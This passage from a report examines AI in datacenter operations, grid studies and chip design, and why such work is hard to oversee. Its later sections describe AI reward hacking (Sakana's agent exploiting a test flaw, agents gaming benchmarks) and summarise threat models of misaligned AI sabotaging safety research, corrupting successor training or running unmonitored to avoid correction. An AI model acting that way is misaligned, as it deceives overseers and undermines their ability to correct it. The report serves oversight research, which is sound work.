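Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 GB of memory. Machine A has 8 processors and 32 GB free, so the job would take half of each, for a score of −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. Machine B has 5 processors and 64 GB free, so the job would take 80% of the processors but only 25% of the memory, for a score of about −4.56. Borg would place the job on A, which has the higher score. Placing it on B would leave 48 GB of memory but only one processor free, and few later jobs could use that much memory with one processor.

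Google tested candidate rules in a simulator using past records of jobs and machines, then tested the best one on recent records that AlphaEvolve had not used. It beat the existing rule, and Google deployed it across its fleet. Measurements after deployment showed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, equivalent to 7,000 machines in a fleet of a million identical ones. By May 2025, the rule had been in production for over a year, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

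The rule is easy to oversee for two reasons. First, it only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad ranking can waste capacity but cannot send a job to a machine that is too small for it. Second, engineers can read the rule. Novikov and colleagues say they chose it over a deep reinforcement learning approach partly because short code is easier to understand, debug and predict than a neural network, and that the rule also performed better.

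The rule is also hard to classify as either planning or live operation. It now acts on jobs without anyone's approval, but the language models that wrote it take no part in those decisions. Engineers could inspect the formula before the rollout, and the same formula runs today. The cooling system's networks, by contrast, improved as they received more data, so a review in the first month would have covered a different system from the one running in the ninth.

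AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Google's Gemini models, which affects successor systems more directly because AlphaEvolve itself uses Gemini. It found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in that training, which made the operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google again limited what could go wrong by letting AlphaEvolve change how the software split the calculation but not the calculation itself.

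### Layout, digital twins and flexible power

Before building a datacenter, engineers increasingly use a digital twin to decide where the racks, pipes and power equipment will go. A digital twin is a computer model of the site that they can later keep updated to match the real building. In 2025 Nvidia published a template for digital twins of large AI datacenters. It combines tools from several suppliers, including Cadence for airflow and cooling and Schneider Electric's ETAP for the electrical system.

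Much of a digital twin is conventional physics simulation. The AI part is mainly a neural network that learns from the results of many slow simulations and then estimates the temperatures for a new layout in seconds, which lets engineers compare far more layouts. The estimates are least reliable for layouts unlike those in the training data, and those may be the ones that look most attractive. Engineers can guard against this by running the full simulation on the design they intend to build, and they have time to do so because this is planning work. The speed and cost figures that Nvidia and its partners publish are vendor claims.

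A twin can remain useful once the site is running, because software agents can practise on it before they control real equipment. Nvidia has also promoted its template for this purpose. One of Nvidia's partners is Phaidra, which sells AI control of datacenter cooling and which Gao co-founded after leaving Google.

Managing power demand is the newer use of AI in datacenters. A grid may have enough capacity for a new datacenter except during the few dozen hours a year when other customers' demand peaks. If the datacenter can use less power in those hours, the utility may be able to connect it sooner.

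*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of software that reduces a datacenter's power use when the local grid is near its peak. The software, from the start-up Emerald AI, ran on a cluster of 256 GPUs in an Oracle datacenter in Phoenix, Arizona. Each job had a label for how much slowing it could tolerate, and the software slowed or paused only the more tolerant jobs. The cluster's power use fell by 25% for three hours, and the jobs stayed within their agreed limits. This is good evidence that the method works at small scale. A large training run like Llama 3.1's uses many times more GPUs on a single job, and slowing some of them can hold up the rest.

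In 2025 Google made commercial agreements with two utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce its machine-learning work when their grids are short of power. *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection from the trade publication Utility Dive, describes several similar projects. Portland General Electric, in Oregon, is investing in AI-powered flexibility to connect datacenters faster, and National Grid is working with the start-up GridCARE to do the same in New York. Some of the larger benefits quoted for such projects are still projections. The energy supplier Calpine Solutions (2026) mentions a 5% cut in electricity costs for all customers, but the figure comes from a hypothetical scenario.

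Unlike cooling, flexible demand ties planning to live operation. If a utility approves a connection because the datacenter has promised to cut its power use, the grid then relies on the software that makes the cuts. If that software failed on a hot afternoon, it would affect people outside the datacenter too.

### How a grid study works

AI systems have so far had a modest role in the studies that decide whether new power plants can connect. To see how modest, it helps to know what a study involves. PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern US states and Washington, DC. Its process, set out in PJM's *Transition Cycle 2, Phase I System Impact Study Results* (2025) and other documents, goes roughly as follows:

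1. A developer applies, with technical data, a deposit and proof that it controls the site. PJM checks that the application is complete.
2. Engineers build computer models of the grid a few years ahead, including upgrades that already have approval. PJM uses three versions, for the summer peak, the winter peak and times of light demand.
3. They add the proposed plants and run a load-flow analysis, which calculates how much power each line would carry in steady conditions and which equipment would be overloaded. The utilities that own the lines analyse the lower-voltage equipment.
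4. PJM chooses upgrades to remove the overloads, estimates what they would cost and divides the bill among the projects that cause them.
5. Developers decide whether to continue. Some drop out, which changes the flows, so PJM runs the analysis again.
6. In the second phase, engineers also check whether generators would stay in step after a fault, and whether circuit breakers could cope with the current from a short circuit. They work out the physical connection in more detail.
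7. A third phase produces the final study, and the parties negotiate an agreement.

A simplified case shows why step 5 causes so much trouble. A line can safely carry 500 MW, but with two new plants running it would carry 540 MW. One plant adds 60 MW to the line and the other adds 20 MW. If a stronger line costs $20 million, the larger plant pays $15 million and the smaller one pays $5 million. If the larger plant then withdraws, the line would carry only 480 MW, so nobody needs the upgrade and the smaller plant owes nothing. Real studies have hundreds of projects and thousands of lines, so a few late withdrawals can change the results for everyone.

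This process covers power plants and storage. A datacenter normally asks its local utility for power and goes through a separate study. Datacenters still depend on the outcome, because the plants that will supply them have to be connected. PJM expects demand to grow by up to 70 GW by 2038, mostly because of datacenters and other large customers.

### What AI does in the studies

In April 2025, PJM (2025) announced a partnership with Google and Tapestry, a grid project of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The first tool in use is HyperQ, which works on step 1. Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog* describes HyperQ as an agent that reads applications of up to 6,000 pages, checks them against PJM's requirements and flags errors. The requirements range from technical diagrams to company letterhead and ink signatures. HyperQ's ability to handle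 such mixed documents suggests that it uses a language model. The article says it does in minutes what used to take weeks, but Google paid for the article, so this is a vendor claim.

PJM has been more cautious. Utility Dive reported that it was too early, when the partnership began, to know how much time the tools would save. The first real test is the 2026 study cycle, for which PJM received 811 applications and accepted 715, with a combined capacity of more than 200 GW. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) confirms that HyperQ is helping with the review and that PJM will evaluate its effect during the cycle. PJM did not say how many errors HyperQ had found or missed.

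HyperQ's mistakes should usually be easy to correct. If HyperQ flags a sound document, a staff member can check the page and overrule it. A missed defect is worse, since a project that lacks the rights to its land could enter the study and later withdraw, forcing PJM to redo some of the calculations. Neither mistake would change the engineering analysis.

That analysis remains the responsibility of people and organisations with legal duties. For example, PJM issued its *AH1-563 Phase II System Impact Study Report* (2026), for a 150 MW project in Illinois, in its own name and under rules that federal regulators have approved. After the final study, PJM, the developer and the utility that owns the lines sign the connection agreement, while Google and Tapestry sign nothing. PJM has also ruled out handing live operation to AI. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Khan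 (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, writes that "the discretion of the operator is more important than ever".

MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, has automated part of its interconnection studies with SUGAR, software from a company called Pearl Street. *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation* (Westphal, 2025) explains that SUGAR covers steps 2 to 4 in the first phase of a study. It builds the models, finds the overloads, picks upgrades, estimates their cost and checks that they solve the problem. SUGAR is conventional power-flow software with written rules for choosing upgrades, although people often mention it alongside AI tools. MISO and Pearl Street published those rules, so a developer who objects to an expensive upgrade can see why the software picked it.

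MISO tested SUGAR by repeating a study it had already completed. SUGAR took days instead of months and found more than 99% of the overloads and other constraints that MISO's existing tools had found. This is a stronger result than any published for HyperQ, because MISO had earlier results to compare with. But in a study with 1,000 constraints, results that match 99% of the time could still differ on ten, and one of those could matter more than the other 990. The comparison also can't reveal an error that SUGAR shares with the existing tools.

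Faster software has not yet made grid connections fast. MISO's 2022 and 2023 study cycles fell behind schedule again while it was introducing the new process, according to RTO Insider's *Suite of Unified Grid Analyses with Renewables (SUGAR)*. In November 2026 federal regulators approved rule changes to speed up the studies. *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process* (Howland, 2026) reports MISO's warning that cycles with about 125 GW of projects would otherwise face delays. Westphal's figures help explain why. The three study phases and the contract negotiations should take about 373 days in total, including about 100 for the first phase. Even if SUGAR cut that phase to zero days, nearly three quarters of the timetable would remain, plus any time lost to late withdrawals.

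Other operators are trying similar tools. Grid Strategies' *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* credits a more efficient process and automation with helping SPP, the operator for the central plains, to study 340 GW in two years, but does not separate the two effects. Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, reported in December that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, is working with MIT on machine learning for connection planning. The US Department of Energy is funding AI tools for connection studies and for real-time support to grid operators, according to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

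Pearl Street thinks SUGAR could also analyse requests from large power users such as datacenters, because the steps are much the same. But ESIG (2025), an association of energy-system engineers, reported after a webinar that Pearl Street was not working with any grid operator or utility to do so in April 2025. If utilities do start using SUGAR this way, AI developers will have a direct interest in the results, which they did not have when the applicants were mostly wind and solar companies.

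### From the chip factory to the warehouse

AI has a longer history in chip manufacturing than in grid planning, and most of the systems are narrow. Some help tune the machines that etch holes into wafers. To get the right depth and shape, engineers must choose gas flows, pressure, power and other settings, and each trial costs money. Kanarik and colleagues (2023), at the equipment maker Lam Research, had engineers and algorithms compete to reach a target on a simulated machine at the lowest cost. Their paper in *Nature*, *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, reports that experienced engineers did better at the start, when data were scarce, and algorithms did better at the fine adjustments near the end. Letting an expert begin and an algorithm finish halved the cost compared with the expert alone. A simulated machine is simpler than a factory, but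 the experiment compared people and software on the same task.

AI also helps design the masks that print a chip's layers. Light spreads as it passes through a mask's fine shapes, so the mask has to differ from the pattern wanted on the wafer, and calculating the difference takes an enormous amount of computing. In 2024 Nvidia announced that TSMC was putting cuLitho, Nvidia's software for this calculation, into production. Most of cuLitho's speed comes from running established methods on GPUs, but Nvidia says it doubled the speed again by adding a generative AI step. The AI proposes a nearly finished mask, and conventional physics software then calculates the final version. This order is reassuring because a poor proposal from the AI should slow the calculation without determining the final mask.

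Chip factories also use AI in live operation. They can't measure every wafer after every step, so some use models that estimate the result from the machine's sensor readings. The memory maker SK hynix has used such a system from Gauss Labs, an affiliated company, since 2022. The estimates help adjust the process for later wafers, and the companies reported that process variation fell by more than 20%. That figure is a vendor claim, though the factory can check the estimates against the wafers it does measure.

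*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, 2023) describes how Microsoft plans the deployment of servers for its cloud. Ordinary mathematical optimization software picks the supplier for each group of servers, the delivery date and the place in the datacenter. Planners used to struggle to find out why it had made a particular choice, and often had to ask engineers.

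The researchers therefore added a language model that acts as an interpreter. A planner might ask what would happen if one supplier could deliver only half its usual quantity. The language model turns the question into a change in the optimizer's code, the optimizer solves the altered problem, and the language model explains the difference in cost. With GPT-4, the system answered about 93% of test questions correctly. The language model helps oversight by making the optimizer easier to question, but a planner may not realise when an answer is wrong.

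Demand forecasting has the least evidence of all these uses. Chip companies must order manufacturing capacity many months before they know what customers will buy, and Intel described in 2019 how it had automated much of its inventory planning with statistical methods. Demand for accelerators is harder to forecast because a single AI developer can change the market with one order and there are few years of past sales to learn from. Google now sells AlphaEvolve for logistics and other planning problems. Beyer (2026), a product manager at Google Cloud, lists the supply-chain software firm Kinaxis among early customers that have solved problems they could not solve before. This is a vendor's claim and is not specific to chips.

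### Who can act, and who checks

The table compares six of these systems. Only HyperQ and Microsoft's assistant appear to use a language model in daily work.

| System and type | Function | Authority to act | Human check | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cooling control (narrow optimizer) | Sets cooling equipment | Acts every five minutes within limits | Operators set the limits and can override it | About 30% better cooling efficiency than before, by Google's figures |
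| AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule (fixed formula, written by language models) | Ranks machines for each job | Acts on live jobs | Engineers could read and test it before rollout | 0.7% of Google's computing resources recovered |
| Emerald AI's power control (narrow optimizer) | Cuts power use at peak times | Slows or pauses jobs | People label how much slowing each job can take | 25% less power for three hours, on 256 GPUs |
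| HyperQ (probably a language model) | Checks grid applications | Flags possible errors | PJM remains responsible for the review | Weeks cut to minutes, a vendor claim; PJM is still evaluating |
| SUGAR (conventional software) | Finds overloads and proposes upgrades | None; it supplies results for a study | MISO is responsible for the study | More than 99% of known constraints found, in days |
| Microsoft's planning assistant (language model and optimizer) | Answers questions about server supply plans | None in the published design | Planners decide | About 93% of test questions answered correctly |

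## What makes this work hard to oversee even when no one intends harm?

Overseeing a model's chip design depends on several conditions, any of which can fail even when no person or AI system intends harm. The engineer who reviews the model's code needs time to read it. The score the model improved has to reflect what the company wants from the chip. A second check has to be able to catch what the first one missed, and if a fault still gets through, the finished machine has to show some sign of it.

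### Feedback loops and time for review

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms, data and code used to build the next system. In the chip technology loop, they design better chips. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots help build more chip factories. The paper estimates that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for how well algorithms use it, could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. That ceiling is speculative, and for oversight it is more useful to compare how long each loop takes. Current practice gives some idea of those times.

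| Loop | What AI improves | Rough length of one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and code | Weeks to months; Anthropic has put out at least five models since April 2026 |
| Chip technology | The design of each chip | More than a year; Jalapeño took about 16 months from the first hires to tape-out, before manufacture and installation |
| Chip production | The number and output of factories | Several years for a new leading-edge factory |

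The software loop may also be getting faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's models' error in predicting unseen code, measured before any further training, has been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the four years before. Broader measures of capability have not sped up as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and researchers disagree about why.

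New AI models come out faster than chips are designed, so a chip team that starts with the best available model will probably replace it several times before tape-out. Each time, engineers who have learned which mistakes the old model tends to make have to learn those of the new one. The finished design will mix work from several models.

Faster design also means more to review each week. Ferreira reported that OpenAI's models helped AMD complete a year's worth of chip development in under five months. If the amount of new code per chip stays the same, reviewers on that schedule would have at least 2.4 times as much to read (12 ÷ 5). They can spend less time on each change, or the company can hire more reviewers, but many companies will be tempted to give part of the review to another AI system.

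Faster design doesn't have to reduce the time for checking. Suppose a 16-month project spends eight months on design and eight on verification. If AI halves the design time and the company leaves verification alone, the project takes 12 months and reviewers keep their eight. If the company halves both, the project takes eight months and reviewers have four. Four months may be enough for the automated tests, since much of verification is simulation, which a company can speed up by adding computers. It is harder to get engineers to understand a design faster. Reviewers can also keep testing while the factory makes the first chips, although a fault found then may require new masks.

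Most chip projects are already late, so companies are under pressure to use any time that AI saves to shorten the schedule. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, the share of projects that fall behind schedule rose from about two thirds to 75% by 2024.

A fixed pause would protect some review time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that developers wait some days after training a new frontier model before they use it for research on AI capabilities. A similar rule for chip projects, such as a two-week wait before a new model could edit production RTL, would add only about 3% to a 16-month schedule, even if the team did no other work in the meantime.

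### How much depends on the chips?

If software accounts for nearly all AI progress, even careful review of chips would miss most of the process. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives some support for that premise. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes the argument in detail. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in any single training run.

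The statement is credible, since Anthropic knows how much computing it used, but "algorithmic progress" covers several things. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of Kaplan's figure, so the split could differ for frontier models. If data does matter this much, hardware still matters too, because developers now use models running on accelerators to generate and filter training data.

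Kaplan does not conclude that hardware has stopped mattering, and calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need it to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI makes a research team four times as productive. With the same computers, progress is only about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55), because the researchers have to wait for experiments. If the company also buys four times the compute, progress is four times as fast. The evaluation organisation METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that this share falls below half after counting the extra compute a company would buy to keep its faster researchers busy. Outsiders can't easily settle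 the matter because, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Some algorithms also work well only at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example of a method that saves 10% on a small training run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. Davidson accepts that this limits how far software could advance without more hardware, but guesses that the effect is small, given how AI companies probably measure their progress.

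Kaplan's statement is a good reason not to treat chip review as a way to slow AI progress, but a weaker reason to neglect it. Even a model whose improvement came entirely from algorithms runs on physical chips, and a design fault in those chips would affect every model that used them.

### Scores that stand in for the goal

An optimizer improves the score people give it, which is usually a proxy, an easily measured substitute for what they want. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, gave a public example in February 2025. Its AI CUDA Engineer used language models to write kernels for Nvidia GPUs, kept the fastest versions and asked for further changes. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company announced kernels 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard library for building AI models.

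Readers who ran Sakana's kernels could not reproduce many of the gains, and one measured a threefold slowdown where the company had reported a large speed-up. Within days, Sakana confirmed that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the check for correct answers. The company apologised, strengthened the test and promised to revise its paper. In its statement, copied on Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana credits outside readers with finding the problem. It also says that the system could find other exploits and that the new test closes "many" of the loopholes.

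The correction was quick because the kernels were public and anyone with a suitable GPU could time them. Outsiders don't have access to the RTL that OpenAI's models rewrote for AMD, so AMD's own engineers would have to notice a similar problem in it.

When a system tries many proposals, even a test flaw that few of them exploit becomes important. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 exploits a gap in the test. An engineer who tries ten has a 0.1% chance of hitting the gap. A system that tries 50,000 has a more than 99% chance, even if it doesn't intend to exploit anything. A proposal that exploits the gap may well get the highest score, because skipping part of a job can make it faster.

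Such gaps are common. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,968 tasks that developers use to test AI agents at a computer's command line. Frontier models could game 323 of them, or 16%, given only the task description. These were general computing tasks, and a chip company's tests have had far more use and scrutiny, so the 16% figure doesn't carry over to them. But a design team that gives an agent a new goal usually has to write a new test for it, and that test won't yet have had the same use and scrutiny.

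A flawed test can do wider damage when developers use it for training as well as evaluation. The US standards agency NIST notes that researchers have long known reinforcement learning can reward unintended solutions. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of practice tasks. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that a mistake in the reward for even one of them can strengthen a model's general tendency to chase scores, and he links some recent alignment incidents to faulty tasks. Training a model on chip design with a weak test might therefore make it worse at chip design and less reliable at other work.

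Datacenters also have proxies, such as the efficiency measure PUE. At the site with a PUE of 1.12, overhead uses 12 units of electricity for every 100 that the servers use. If the cooling system lets the rooms get warmer, overhead might fall to 10 units while the fans inside the servers speed up and use 3 more. PUE counts those fans as computing equipment, so it improves to 113 ÷ 103, or about 1.10, even though the site's total consumption has risen from 112 units to 113.

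People who set limits on AI development face the same difficulty. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, the error measure that Cotra and Denain studied. Kaplan objects that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4.5 has a lower (better) loss than the company's reasoning model o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but it scores lower on Anthropic's index of capabilities, 137 against 149. A limit set between those two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model.

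The usual remedy is to judge the result with a test that the optimizer had no access to. *AlphaEvolve*'s scheduling rule went through such a test before Google deployed it. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses the same method to study gaming in thousands of agent runs, some of them on GPU kernels. The agents could see their scores on one set of tests, and the researchers then ran the resulting code on another. If only the first score rises, the agent has learned to do better on the visible tests without getting better at the task. Zhong and colleagues go further by having AI systems alternately attack and repair a test, which closes many of its gaps before anyone relies on it.

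These remedies work best when the true result arrives soon. Anyone can time a kernel in seconds and discard it if it is slow. With a chip, estimates of area, power and speed determine which design goes to the factory, and engineers can measure the actual chip only months later.

### One mistake in the design, the tests and the review

Chip companies check a design more than once to protect against individual errors. A second check adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. When several checks fail for one shared reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

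Suppose two checks each miss 10% of faults. The share that gets past both is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If a company uses two checks that each catch 90% of faults, the first will miss 100 of every 1,000. If the checks are independent, the second misses 10% of those, so 10 faults escape. If both checks have exactly the same blind spots, the second catches nothing new and all 100 escape. If half of the faults that the first check missed also get past the second, 50 escape. Each check has the same success rate in all three cases, so the company can't tell from those rates how well it is protected.

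A language model designing the 16-entry buffer described earlier could misread an ambiguous sentence in the specification and write RTL that raises the "full" signal at the seventeenth entry. If an engineer asked for tests, the same model could write one that expects the signal at the seventeenth entry, and the circuit would pass. A fresh copy of the model, reviewing the code against the specification, could misread the sentence the same way and approve it. The engineer would then have a design, a passing test and a favourable review that all depend on the same misreading.

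Verification teams already use AI widely enough for this to matter. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of 604 respondents said they used it beyond pilot projects, and generating tests was among the leading uses. The survey counted older machine-learning methods as AI, and only 9.0% of respondents described AI as broadly integrated across their verification work. So most teams probably still have people or conventional tools between the steps that AI handles. The vendors' new agents are designed to handle those intermediate steps too.

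Using a different model for the review should help, though perhaps less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Reviewing a chip design is a different task from answering benchmark questions, but the result is a reason not to treat two companies' models as independent reviewers.

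People share blind spots too. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran every version on a million test cases. The programs failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Human review is therefore an imperfect standard of comparison, but it still has an advantage over three uses of one model, because a colleague with a different background may know what the specification was meant to say, or may ask the person who wrote it.

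Conventional tools offer more independence than another reviewer. An equivalence checker compares a rewrite with the original design without interpreting the specification, so it would flag a rewrite that moved a signal from the sixteenth entry to the seventeenth. A new design has no original to compare with, so a person needs to write at least the most important requirements before the model starts. A company can also measure how much its checks overlap by planting known faults in a copy of the design and recording which faults each check finds. The company would learn more from this than from adding a third reviewer of unknown independence.

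Some faults escape every check because nobody wrote down the requirement that would reveal them. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes products that fail even though each block is correct, the tests are complete and the software starts up in emulation. They fail because of interactions between parts that different teams own and have checked separately, such as the power controls and the firmware. AI may help here, since one system could read far more of the design than any single engineer. But it would need documents that state how the parts should behave together.

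### Wrong results without an error message

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error, which makes it harder to deal with than a fault that causes a crash or an alarm. In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Dixit and colleagues at Meta traced missing files to one core of one processor. When the core calculated the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53, it returned 0 instead of 156. The software therefore treated a file as empty and skipped it. The same core did many similar calculations correctly. Meta then tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of processors with faults of this general kind.

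Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported similar results the same year in *Cores that don't count*. They estimated that a few cores in every several thousand machines compute some things wrongly. One core made a consistent mistake when encrypting data and the reverse mistake when decrypting it, so a test on that core alone came out right, but any other machine that tried to read the data got gibberish. This was a common-cause failure in hardware, because the same fault affected both the work and the check.

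Both studies concerned ordinary processors, but silent data corruption also affects training runs. In its first Gemini report, in 2023, Google said it expected this to happen every week or two. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, and attributes six of them to silent data corruption. That is about one every nine days, close to Google's estimate, though both companies could count only the cases that somebody noticed.

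More recently, Meta put the rate of faulty devices at roughly one in a thousand in *How Meta keeps its AI hardware reliable* (2025). A cluster the size of the one used for Llama 3 would then contain about 16 of them. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained language models on machines that a cloud provider had removed from service for silent errors, and compared each step with the same step on healthy machines. Most of the individual errors were small, but some models ended up with noticeably different weights, and in some cases the training error suddenly jumped.

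Most silent corruption comes from manufacturing defects and wear, and these studies give no reason to think that AI-designed circuits have more of it. But they do show how long a machine can produce wrong answers before anyone looks at the hardware. An engineer who sees a model behaving oddly will suspect the data or the training code first. Large training runs also combine results from many devices at every step, so one device's error can reach every copy of the model.

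Operators have good defences against faults in individual devices. They run calculations with known answers on idle machines, and repeat suspicious steps on different hardware. If two devices disagree, at least one is wrong. But this method relies on a working device of the same type giving the right answer. If the design is wrong, every copy of the chip makes the same mistake, so comparing them doesn't reveal it.

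Intel's Pentium processor had a design fault of this kind in 1994, when people did all the work. Its division circuit used a lookup table with some missing entries, so it gave slightly wrong answers for a small number of inputs. Intel estimated that the fault would affect about one in nine billion random divisions. The mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed it because a long calculation about prime numbers gave a different result on an older computer. Intel took a $475 million charge for replacing the processors.

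Since then, chip companies have used formal proof much more for arithmetic, which can rule out a fault like the Pentium's if the proof covers the whole circuit. Where it does not, comparing results with a different kind of chip is still useful, as it was for Nicely. The runs that compared Jalapeño's scores with those of Nvidia hardware were a similar check. They would be more sensitive if engineers compared individual calculations as well as final scores. However, different chips round numbers slightly differently, so engineers have to decide how large a difference counts as a fault.

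### How often ordinary errors get through

The best regular measure of how often chip design errors go unnoticed until manufacture is first-silicon success, the share of projects whose first manufactured version is good enough for production. Siemens EDA found a share of 5% in 2026, down from 14.4% two years earlier. The 2026 figure comes from 320 respondents on custom-chip projects, so it represents about 16 people. If the sample were random, the true figure would probably lie between about 3% and 7%. The sample was not random, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall.

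Semiconductor Engineering gives earlier figures of around 30% historically and then 24%, before the drop to 14% in 2024. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that until 2022 the survey recruited people from industry lists, including members of Siemens' own training site, and that since 2024 it has used an outside firm to find qualified engineers. That change could account for part of the fall from 24% to 14%. The fall from 14.4% to 5% is more reliable because it took place under the new method.

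The companies that build AI infrastructure may be worse than average at getting a chip right on the first manufacturing attempt. Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* says that in the 2024 results, first-silicon success fell especially sharply among firms that used to buy chips and now design their own, including the large cloud providers. These firms have less experience with chip design and often want the most complicated chips.

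When the first version of a chip fails, an error has got past simulation, proof and sign-off, but engineers have caught it in the lab before customers depended on the chip, so this is not necessarily a failure of oversight. Errors that reach products are more worrying. In the survey, respondents who work on FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure after manufacture, reported more bugs escaping into production than before. Logic errors remain a major reason that custom chips need another version, but Siemens EDA also lists firmware, security, power and timing.

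Chips have become more complex over the same period, so it would be wrong to blame AI for these results. But the figures show that widespread use of AI in verification has not yet stopped the decline. Almost every new chip comes back from the factory with unintended faults, so anyone looking for sabotage can't treat another fault as evidence by itself.

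## What kinds of sabotage do published threat models describe?

Most chip faults are accidents, but someone could also cause one on purpose. A threat model describes who might commit sabotage, why, what access they would need and what would result. Researchers have published several for AI companies since 2024, mostly covering training data, software and safety research. Little has been published on AI systems sabotaging hardware, so much of what follows applies arguments about software to chips and datacenters, where they fit less well.

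Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, borrow a test from criminal investigation, under which an AI system or an employee is dangerous only if they have the means, motive and opportunity to do harm. In chip design, opportunity has changed the most. AlphaChip could only choose where memory blocks went, while OpenAI's models have rewritten the code that defines AMD's circuits.

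### Misaligned AI systems

A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* (2024), by Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, gave an early account of what such a system might do inside a company. Hubinger was writing about systems far more capable than the models of that time but short of superintelligence.

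In these accounts, an AI system usually commits sabotage to avoid correction. Developers who discovered its unintended aims would retrain or replace it, so it would have a reason to interfere with research that might expose those aims. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a threat model in which an AI research assistant sabotages safety research at the company that built it, making both current and future models more dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute's test scenarios vary whether the research would lead to changes in the assistant itself or in another model, to see whether that affects the assistant's behaviour.

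*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a workshop of 20 experts, describes AI agents that corrupt the training of later models, falsify safety experiments, or fail to report harmful behaviour when asked to judge another AI system. It also warns that agents could compromise the servers on which a company develops its models, the closest of its threats to datacenter sabotage. The paper calls for safeguards to be in place by the time a company would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. That threshold counts only software work, so a company could hand most of its chip design to AI without crossing it.

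Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has the most detailed list, with eight ways a model might help bring about a catastrophe. Two directly concern successor systems. A model could leave weaknesses in the company's code for a later model to exploit, or tamper with a later model's training data. The others are weak or falsified safety research, copies of the model running outside the company or unmonitored inside it, and sabotage at other AI developers or in governments. None of the eight is about designing chips or datacenters. Anthropic kept the same list in its August report, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

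In February, Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but not negligible. It acknowledged that nobody understands the full range of such risks well, but argued that its eight pathways, together with others that the same safeguards would address, cover the vast majority of the danger. This argument is less convincing for chip design, because a chip usually passes through several organisations. The safeguards include automatic monitoring of code changes inside Anthropic, but the company says it can see much less of what its models do for other organisations.

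### Insiders

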